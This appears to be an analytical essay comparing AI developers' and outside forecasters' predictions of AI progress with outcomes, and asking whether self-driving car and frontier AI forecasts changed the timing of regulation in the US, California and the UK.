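A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that Amodei told Patel in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. The complaint is weakened by the fact that the two forecasts were about different events. In 2023 Amodei was describing a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in a conversation of about an hour. His 2025 forecast was about a model that would outperform almost everyone at almost everything, which is much harder.

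Hassabis, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. In autumn 2024 he said AGI could be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 he said three to five years. The AI Forecast Ledger also lists a range of five to ten years. Together, his 2025 statements allow any date from 2028 to 2035, which is too wide a range to plan a law around. His test for AGI is specific, though. The system should invent a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. Solving problems that people have already posed would not be enough.

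Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. Like Musk's 50 percent dates, this forecast will get the same Brier score whether or not AGI arrives by then.

Musk's forecast for 2025 failed, although jessicata calls it "mostly false" because AI was already better than people at some things. He replaced it with a forecast for 2026, which is easier to refute because he defined superintelligence as being smarter than any human at *anything*. One ordinary task at which a capable person still beats every model would disprove it.

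### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, made the most useful comparison of developers with other forecasters. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd says that anyone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18" months would have done well, which corresponds to a slip ratio between 1 and 3.

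| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd, again above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
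| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. OpenAI's apparent solution concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of such a result by December 2027. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

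The researchers' date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and it was about 29 years away. If the September solution stands, it took less than two years, a slip ratio of about 0.06. A few people came much closer. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, according to jessicata. If a later OpenAI model counts, the solution came later than he forecast, with a slip ratio of about 1.6.

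Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. *METR time horizons now 10x year* shows that the length of task models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The two trends differ by a factor of 11 after two years, so a forecast halfway between them was much too low. Second, Todd misjudged how test scores rise. Low scores tend to multiply as models improve, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

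Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, conflict with METR's. If models passed three hours at 80 percent in April, Astra's figure at that level was probably not as low as 70 minutes in September. The 12 hours match METR's February estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so Huxiu may have reported that model's results as Astra's.

Todd's rule of "six to 18" is useful but limited by the length of his window. A six-month forecast made at the start of an 18-month window can have a slip ratio of at most 3 by the end, because any event that took longer has not happened yet. The rule therefore describes the forecasts that came true, not how late the others will be. Those others are censored, like Musk's claim for 2025, whose slip ratio had passed 1.5 by December 2026.

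The window also excludes the AGI dates that matter most to a regulator, because none of them has arrived yet. Applying the rule of reading "two years" as "two to six years" to those dates would be an extrapolation. Most of the measures Todd reports are test scores and revenues, which are published regularly. How well AI does an ordinary job is harder to forecast and check. All the forecasts also cover the same period of rapid progress, so the faster trend since 2024 could by itself explain most of the errors.

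### Other panels and surveys

A group of enthusiasts did better than Todd's panels. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey, and most of the forecasters found it through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

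| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
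| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to high | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy risk rating to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. On the three risk ratings, their median probabilities give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, although three questions are too few to judge their accuracy. Their largest error on these ratings was for biological and similar weapons. Many doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. That timing is consistent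 with Amodei's 2023 forecast to the US Senate of two to three years.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an August 2024 figure for OpenAI as the starting point. The forecast would still have been too low with the correct figure. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and the forecasters mostly assumed it would double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

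*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of its pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd cites 70 to 90 percent. Those figures correspond to slip ratios between about 1.1 and 1.5, so the scenario came much closer to the actual pace than the surveys of researchers did. The grade for METR's task lengths depended on the version of the forecast used. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of the intended trajectory but only 0.66 times that of the published graph, which contained an error.

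The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and superforecasters, has the longest record of forecasts that put AI progress too late. In 2022 its experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system won gold in July 2025, according to Gizmodo, so the slip ratios (actual time divided by forecast time) are about 0.4 and 0.2.

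The institute's newer expert panel gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, beats any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The panel disagrees with the companies, as the Gizmodo headline indicates, but nearly one chance in four of so large a change is still a strong reason for a regulator to prepare. The panel expected AI to help with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. One member thought thousands of bottlenecks would become visible only after other work had sped up.

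Researchers' long-range forecasts also depend on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. In the same survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 2116. Anything able to do every task would seem able to do every job, so part of the 69-year gap is an effect of wording. A company could therefore cite 2116 and a campaigner 2047 from the same survey.

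Specialists who measure AI have also underestimated its progress. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher forecast that by the end of the year models would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with a 60 percent range of 15 to 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* retracted that forecast the next month, when the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. The new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

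METR's measurements were also becoming less precise. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. A forecast stated in METR hours for 2027 may therefore be impossible to resolve.

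The boldest forecasters looked best in a period when progress sped up, just as cautious forecasters looked best during the self-driving delays, so this record doesn't establish that bold forecasters are better in general. Accuracy also depends heavily on the question. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, correctly predicted that no system would solve more than four of a set of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. But he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, about the coming progress in mathematics, which proved right.

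### Technical, workplace and economic forecasts

The developers' record is weak evidence for the common view that they are good at forecasting what AI will be able to do and bad at forecasting its effects. Three of their five settled technical forecasts were hits, compared with none of the three about work. If the three hits had fallen at random among the eight forecasts, all three would have been technical about 18 percent of the time. Two of the three hits, Altman's novel insights and OpenAI's small discoveries, are also nearly the same forecast.

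Outcomes give better evidence that AI's abilities have advanced faster than its performance on real work. In the same autumn that AI was solving famous mathematical problems, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met its standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra, averaging 82 percent when people graded the work against that standard. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

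Those trials cover one small organization with demanding standards, and work at 82 percent of an employee's standard could still save a lot of time. But the trials are consistent with OpenAI's uneven results for its own agents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October Ars Technica report that coding agents were producing more code but not more finished software. On this evidence, Amodei's forecast that AI might do most or all of software engineering by January 2027 looks unlikely to come true.

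Use of AI at work has nevertheless grown faster than the outside panels expected, reaching 5.7 percent of tasks. Revenue, an economic measure, has also grown faster than they expected. The outside forecasters therefore underestimated how fast technical progress, use and sales would advance, and the common view describes them poorly.

Developers can err the other way on revenue, by forecasting too much. According to *The Wire*, TechCrunch reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below the company's own projection. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had already passed what superforecasters expected for the end of the year, largely because Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

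Employment is the one area where expecting little change has been right so far. Todd and most of the forecasters he compares expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now, and there has been none. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. In his May 2025 warning about entry-level jobs, Amodei also said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a hostile scorecard, already calls the jobs forecast unlikely. That verdict is premature, because more than three years remain and employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations is already lower than expected. None of the developers' employment forecasts in the table is due yet, so nobody can say whether developers forecast economic effects less accurately than technical ones.

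### Developers who were too slow

OpenAI's most cautious forecast was one of its least accurate. In November 2025 the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It published its Navier–Stokes solution ten months later, which gives a slip ratio of about 0.4 if the forecast date is taken as the start of 2028. OpenAI had not ruled out an earlier date, so an analyst scoring forecasts as hits or misses would still count this one as a hit. But a government that had planned for significant discoveries in 2028 would have been over a year late.

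Schrittwieser's forecast that models would be able to work a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 was also cautious. By METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, about halfway to his deadline. That estimate is for 50 percent success, which is a low standard for a full day's work. At 80 percent success, models had only reached about three hours by April.

The clearest error came from Meta. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4 answered such questions correctly in 2023. LeCun wanted the field to replace this method, so he had an interest in predicting that it would hit permanent limits, just as other developers have an interest in predicting rapid progress. The AI Forecast Ledger still lists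 his forecast that human-level AI is a decade away as pending.

### Where the contrast with self-driving cars holds

The contrast between self-driving and frontier AI forecasts is well supported for tasks with checkable answers. AI passed hard tests in mathematics and programming years before most outside forecasters expected, and separately recruited groups of experts, superforecasters and researchers all underestimated its progress. In self-driving, driverless taxis arrived in San Francisco several years before Brooks predicted, but developers repeatedly failed to deliver a product by the dates they had forecast.

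The evidence is much weaker for the developers. The five settled technical forecasts come from three companies and mostly concern 2026. They carry about as much information as 1.7 independent forecasts, given an average correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The correct forecasts are about mathematics and software, while the one settled forecast about general intelligence, Musk's, was wrong.

The two sets of forecasts also differ in how far ahead they were made. All eight settled or overdue AI forecasts were made less than two years ahead, while the 13 self-driving forecasts ranged from one and a half to seven years ahead. Waymo was also right when it forecast, about a year ahead, that it would open in five more cities. A fair comparison would need AI forecasts made three to five years ahead, and most of those in the table fall due between 2028 and 2030.

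There is still good reason to expect some of the difference to last. A proof only has to work once, so a model can try a problem many times and a computer can easily reject the failures. A driverless car has to succeed almost every time, and its developer needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that it does. Many jobs are closer to driving in this respect, so developers' dates for AI that can do a job reliably may slip more like the dates for driverless cars. Too few of the dates for such AI have passed to test this.

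## Whether forecasts changed the timing of self-driving rules

A missed launch date matters to a regulator mainly if someone wrote, hurried or dropped a rule because of it. Legislators often quoted developers' dates, but they could have quoted them without acting on them. Three tests help to tell the difference:

- Did the decision-maker cite the forecast as a reason to act?
- Did the timing follow the forecast, so that the rule came after it and moved when the date moved?
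- Do other causes explain the timing just as well?

The first test is the weakest, because politicians can quote a convenient date to support a bill they already wanted. The third is the hardest to meet. Suppose a state passes a law on driverless vans a year after Northway's announcement, and its legislators quote the announcement. If neighboring states where Northway has no plans pass similar laws that year, the forecast probably made little difference.

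### What developers told Congress

Developers asked Congress to act before most of them had told it when their self-driving cars would be ready. In *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google* (2016), Urmson told a Senate committee in March 2016 that 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years. Five states had passed laws, each with different definitions. He asked Congress to "move swiftly" to let the transportation secretary approve new designs that were at least as safe as existing standards required, but he did not say when Google's cars would be ready. AFP's *Industry calls for fast lane for self-driving cars* (2016) reports that GM, Lyft and the parts maker Delphi also wanted consistent national rules.

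Eno Center for Transportation's *Industry Urges Congress to Act on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) reports that the industry had long discouraged federal policy but reversed its position when as many as 20 states were considering nearly 60 bills. The change was probably more gradual, since Google had asked for federal action a year earlier. Developers asked for one national framework and more exemptions from existing standards, and several opposed detailed new standards.

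The exemptions mattered because federal safety standards are written for cars with human drivers and require equipment such as brake pedals. A company that wants to sell a car without that equipment needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), usually for no more than 2,500 cars a year. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals does not need an exemption.

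| Hearing | Witness | Date given | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, Senate | Google | None | New federal power to approve designs |
| February 2017, House | GM | None | Exemptions for highly automated vehicles |
| February 2017, House | Volvo | Level 4 on selected commuter roads in 2021 | No state rules and no "traditional rulemaking" by Congress |
| February 2017, House | Toyota | None | One national framework and updated standards |
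| February 2017, House | Lyft | A pilot in a major city in 2017 (a goal) | More exemptions and updated standards |
| June 2017, Senate | Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers | Level 4 around 2021; Level 5 on sale around 2025 or later | More and longer exemptions; limits on state rules |
| January 2018, Senate | Bosch, a parts maker | Level 4 early in the 2020s | Pass the Senate's bill |
| January 2018, Senate | Zoox, a robotaxi start-up | No launch date | Pass the Senate's bill; no standards before there are data |

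Companies were more careful in front of Congress than elsewhere. At a February 2017 hearing, GM's Michael Ableson said the exact date would depend on how quickly GM could gather safety data (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). Nine months later, GM gave investors a date of 2019, which senators soon quoted.

In early 2017, the harm from a "patchwork" of state laws was also mostly a prediction. When a representative asked for a state or local law that had affected Lyft's testing, Lyft's witness could name only proposals. Ableson said GM had had no trouble testing in three states. The companies' worry was still reasonable, since Lyft had dealt with conflicting city rules for ride-hailing.

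### Data for exemptions but not for standards

In June 2017 the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers (2017), which represented twelve carmakers, told the Senate that there were not enough data to begin writing standards for self-driving cars. It warned that premature rules would "stifle innovation". Tim Kentley-Klay, the chief executive of Zoox, made the same argument in January 2018, saying that standards should be based on data and "we do not quite have the data yet" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Driving Automotive Innovation and Federal Policies*, 2019). Zoox was designing a car without traditional controls, so it had a direct interest in exemptions.

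The Alliance argued that exempt cars would produce the data regulators needed to write good standards. This was how it explained calling the technology too new for standards but ready for thousands more cars on the road, which may seem inconsistent.

Nidhi Kalra of RAND found a flaw in this plan. She told the House subcommittee that nobody had a way to show that a self-driving car was at least as safe as an ordinary one, which is what companies usually argue when they seek an exemption. She also saw "no reason to believe" that companies would reach the existing cap. Kalra, who disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company, wanted the government to develop safety tests quickly and then set a pass mark, which would be lower for small controlled trials than for general sale. She compared the cars to teenage drivers, who need practice on real roads but put other people at risk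 while they get it.

Gill Pratt of Toyota also declined to give a date for removing the driver. He said policymakers had to decide how safe self-driving cars needed to be, and he doubted that matching human drivers would be enough. He asked whether the public would accept 34,999 deaths a year caused by machines if human drivers killed 35,000. He thought millions of test miles would be necessary but probably insufficient, and he wanted regulators to accept billions of simulated miles if developers could show that the simulations were valid.

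Congress heard other cautious forecasts. In 2016 Mary Cummings of Duke University told the Senate that self-driving cars would not be ready until developers replaced "superficial demonstrations" with evidence-based tests. In 2018 Randy Avent, president of Florida Polytechnic University, expected adoption to be slower than many were predicting, and wrote in his testimony that full self-driving would arrive in 2025 or later. The record of the June 2017 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Paving the Way for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), includes a Reuters article in which the credit-rating firm Moody's puts US adoption "several decades" away. Legislators had a range of forecasts to choose from, but those they quoted in support of legislation mostly predicted an early arrival.

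### The SELF DRIVE and AV START bills

The two bills that came out of these hearings easily meet the first test. John Thune, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 2017 that manufacturers were increasingly confident of having fully self-driving technology ready by 2021, and that the government "must be ready to keep pace". In January 2018, Senator Gary Peters cited GM's date of 2019 and Ford's of 2021. Senator Bill Nelson said that whether GM met its date "depends on us and our legislation".

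Representative Debbie Dingell made the clearest link between a forecast date and a policy in February 2017. She asked the five witnesses whether the update to the safety standards would probably not be finished by the companies' launch dates. Four said yes. Pratt was unsure because he hoped NHTSA could speed up if the need was great enough, though Eno reported that all five agreed. Comparing the time needed for the update with the forecast launch dates led her to ask whether more exemptions could serve as an interim path.

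The timing of the bills also fits the developers' forecasts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017), the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act on 6 September 2017, and the Senate committee approved the similar AV START Act on 4 October. The House bill would have raised the exemption cap from 2,500 cars a year for each manufacturer to 25,000 at first and 100,000 by the third year. The Senate bill's cap would have started at 15,000 and risen to 80,000. If the House bill had become law at the end of 2017, its highest cap would have applied from about the start of 2020, in time for the launches promised for 2021.

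The case for influence is weaker on the third test. Robert Latta, who sponsored the House bill, opened a June 2017 hearing on 14 draft bills without mentioning a launch date. His remarks in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Self-Driving Vehicle Legislation* (2018) give other reasons: more than 40,000 road deaths the year before, 80 state bills, and tests under way in Europe, Australia, Japan and China. He said the technology was at an early stage. The state bills explain why Congress wanted to limit state rules in 2017 at least as well as the forecast launch dates do. The dates better explain the large number of exemptions, because Dingell's argument for a stopgap made sense only if the cars would arrive before the standards.

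Neither bill became law. Route Fifty's *Auto Industry Tells Congress to Pump Brakes On Self-Driving Car Regulation* reported in January 2018 that four senators had placed holds on AV START, meaning they would block a quick vote, over safety and cybersecurity concerns. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, warned of "irrational exuberance". Two months later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Opponents also objected that the bill would limit state rules before federal standards existed, and that companies could push injured passengers into private arbitration. In December 2018, the sponsors tried and failed to attach the bill to larger legislation, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

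GM's forecast date was only a year away when the Senate let the bill die. The forecasts helped get self-driving cars onto the legislative agenda, but they did not persuade senators who doubted the cars would be safe.

### Federal rules from 2016 to 2026

The forecasts influenced the government's first national policy less than its date suggests. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation published voluntary guidance that asked developers to assess their own cars' safety and offered states a model policy. Ford and Volvo had announced their 2021 dates only a month before, but the department had promised the guidance in January. Government Technology's *Cybersecurity, Privacy and Safety Among Self-Driving Car Concerns Raised During Senate Hearing* noted in March that the department was more eager than Congress to remove obstacles to the cars.

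After the bills failed, events on the road mattered more than forecasts. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order took effect within days because it used powers NHTSA already had. It was meant to gather information about crashes that were already happening, so it did not depend on any company's launch date.

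Changing the standards took longer. In March 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without a steering wheel, two years after proposing the change. In April 2025 the Transportation Department announced a new framework that eased crash reporting and opened an exemption program to vehicles built in the United States. That September it announced plans to rewrite other standards for cars without manual controls. Officials emphasized competition with China.

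Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a later proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Tesla's October 2024 forecast that it would be producing its pedal-less Cybercab in 2026 may have had some influence. But Zoox already had cars without pedals, and the administration was easing regulations in many industries, so the cause is unclear under the third test.

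The rules on how the cars behave are easier to explain. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for driverless cars on the road in response to mishaps. The same month, DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026) described public scrutiny after the cars caused traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctioned during power outages. Chenoweth's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports that driverless trucks are also meeting public wariness and lawsuits as they move from testing to deployment.

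### California

A California law signed in September 2012 required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to adopt rules for testing and operating self-driving cars by 1 January 2015. At the signing ceremony, Sergey Brin of Google forecast that ordinary people would experience the cars within five years.

The legislature had already passed the bill when Brin made his forecast, so the forecast cannot have caused its passage, though Google had supported the bill and legislators knew of the company's ambitions. Competition between states for the industry is another plausible cause, since Nevada had passed the first such law in 2011. The deadline fell more than two years before Brin's date. A sensible regulator that took his forecast seriously would want that lead time, but a legislature that simply wanted prompt rules might have chosen the same deadline.

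The DMV finished its rules for tests with a human driver in 2014 but missed the statutory deadline for the rest. Its December 2015 draft rules for public use required a licensed driver in the car, and Urmson complained to the Senate that this excluded fully self-driving cars. The final rules, which allowed cars with nobody aboard, took effect in April 2018. Treated as a forecast, the statutory deadline had a slip ratio of about 2.4, slightly worse than the median of 2.2 for the technical claims of developers other than Tesla.

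The delay seems to have done little harm and some good. Waymo received the first permit to test without a driver in October 2018, about seven months after the rules took effect, and Cruise did not charge for driverless rides until 2022. If the DMV had met its deadline with rules like those in the 2015 draft, it would have had to rewrite them before any driverless service could start.

California's early rules required companies to report how often their self-driving systems disengaged during tests, and the state published the figures. Pratt argued that this encouraged companies to test on easy roads to make their numbers look good. Ableson disagreed, pointing out that GM tested in difficult conditions in San Francisco and published its figures anyway. Companies could have had both an incentive to test on easy roads for good publicity and an incentive to test on hard roads to learn quickly.

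### The United Kingdom

The British government adopted an optimistic date for driverless cars. In the November 2017 budget, the chancellor, Philip Hammond, said the government wanted fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021. Ministers treated this goal as a realistic date, and in early 2019 the transport department said it was on track.

Some of the legal work fits that schedule. Parliament passed an act on insurance for automated vehicles in 2018. The same year, the government asked the Law Commissions, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to begin a three-year review of driverless vehicle law. They reported in January 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government expects the act to take full effect in the second half of 2027, about six years after the cars were supposed to arrive.

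The 2021 date passes the first test and partly passes the second, because it helps to explain when the review began but not what happened afterwards. Once the date had passed without driverless cars, ministers had less reason to hurry, and the act followed the report by more than two years. The government also had other motives for starting early, as it wanted to attract investment and present Britain as a leader in the technology after the vote to leave the European Union.

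A later change is better evidence that companies' plans can affect the timing of a rule. In June 2025 the government brought forward permits for small commercial pilots from 2027 to spring 2026, and Uber said it was ready to start one with the British developer Wayve. Driverless taxis were already operating commercially in the United States, so ministers did not have to rely on a promise alone. They also expected the industry to create jobs, which would have been a reason to act sooner whatever date Uber gave.

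### What the missed dates cost

The best evidence that forecasts led to premature rules is the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that almost passed. It was meant to prepare for driverless cars that Congress expected in 2021. The bill would have stopped states from regulating how these cars are designed and perform, at a time when no federal standard covered their driving. This would have weakened the California regulator that suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, because Cruise might have been able to argue that the state had no power to do so.

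Kalra gave airbags as an older example of the risk. They were patented in the 1950s and did not become mandatory until the 1990s, yet the early designs were still wrong. Engineers had designed them to protect a man without a seat belt, and she said their force could have killed someone of her size. But the House bill never became law, and California replaced its 2015 draft before it took effect. Rules written too early for self-driving cars therefore did little damage, apart from some differences in state definitions.

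There is also a good case that the missed dates did little harm, because the cars were late enough that delayed rules often still arrived in time. Kentley-Klay told the Senate in 2018 that Michigan, Florida and probably Arizona already allowed cars with nobody behind the wheel, but that no developer was running them because the technology was not ready. He was slightly wrong, since Waymo had begun such tests in Arizona a few months earlier, but few companies were being held back. Kalra was also right about the exemption cap. NHTSA granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020, to the delivery company Nuro, which never came close to using its full allowance. Waymo built the largest US driverless taxi service with cars that kept their steering wheels. The main exception was GM, which wanted a car without one.

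The harm from missing rules is harder to dismiss. In 2017 Kalra asked for federal safety tests and a pass mark, but in July 2026 the government was still developing requirements for how the cars behave. By then Waymo was carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week in California alone. A national test might have covered dark traffic signals and blocked junctions before the problem appeared on San Francisco's streets.

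The early forecasts helped steer Congress towards exemptions that hardly anyone turned out to need. Dingell's comparison made new standards look too slow because self-driving cars seemed to be about four years away. With a slip ratio of 2, a launch promised in February 2017 for the end of 2021 would have happened near the end of 2026. A process that took "several years" would then have finished in time, even if it had spent the first few years collecting data.

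Forecasts were probably not the main cause of the delay in setting standards. Developers said the data needed for standards did not exist, so they would have opposed early standards whatever dates they forecast. NHTSA could have started work without a new law, but it lacked expertise. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Nextgov that the agency needed to understand the technology better and that the AV START bill gave it no extra resources to do so. The senators who blocked the bill were worried about safety, not about whether the cars would arrive in 2021 or 2026. On this evidence, more accurate forecasts would have strengthened the case for starting work on standards in 2017, but Congress and NHTSA might still have put it off.

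## Whether forecasts changed the timing of frontier AI rules

Self-driving companies mostly gave Congress dates to get easier access to the road, while frontier AI developers have often used theirs to ask for rules on their own products. The same tests can be used to judge whether anyone acted on those dates in four episodes between 2023 and 2026: whether decision-makers cited the forecast, whether the rule's timing followed it, and whether other causes explain the timing equally well.

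### Biological weapons in two to three years

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, describes six months of tests that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued for two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. Many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack.

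This forecast is hedged and conditional. "Substantial risk" could mean 20 percent or 60 percent, so an analyst would list it separately from the firm forecasts. The forecast of public danger is void because the leading developers did add safeguards. An analyst could still ask whether, between July 2025 and July 2026, a model without safeguards could have supplied everything a non-expert lacked.

The developers' own decisions came at almost exactly the time Amodei had forecast, though both companies first acted as a precaution. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. In July, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* shows that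 it was still classifying new models this way in 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The two decisions therefore show when developers could no longer rule out the danger, which is a lower standard than the one in Amodei's testimony, and one of them was made by his own company.

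Trials with human participants provide more direct evidence, and their results are mixed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude 4 models without safeguards wrote much better plans than those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

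AI made no clear difference in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core steps of producing a virus, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. Its 95 percent interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial also tested models from the start of Amodei's window, so later models may have helped more.

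The forecast was therefore about right for knowledge and planning, but nobody has shown that models supplied "all the missing pieces" by July 2026. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 seems to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. This supports the direction of the forecast, but Amodei described more help than that.

### What Congress did with the warning

Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records that before any witness spoke, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told the witnesses that a number of them had "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. In his written testimony, Amodei had given a timeline of two to three years and called it a risk. Blumenthal left out the later year and most of the hedging.

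Blumenthal said the aim of the hearing was to write "real laws, enforceable laws". Amodei wanted tighter security for chips and trained models, mandatory safety tests before release, and money for research on testing. He accepted that strict tests might substantially slow AI development. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for advanced models, but Congress did not adopt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated four months after Amodei's forecast window closed, reports that Congress had still not passed a law giving broad powers to regulate AI.

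Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the AI provisions Congress did pass were in the annual defense bill. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, the bill enacted in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on policy for advanced AI and AGI. This is a much weaker measure than mandatory tests for every powerful new model.

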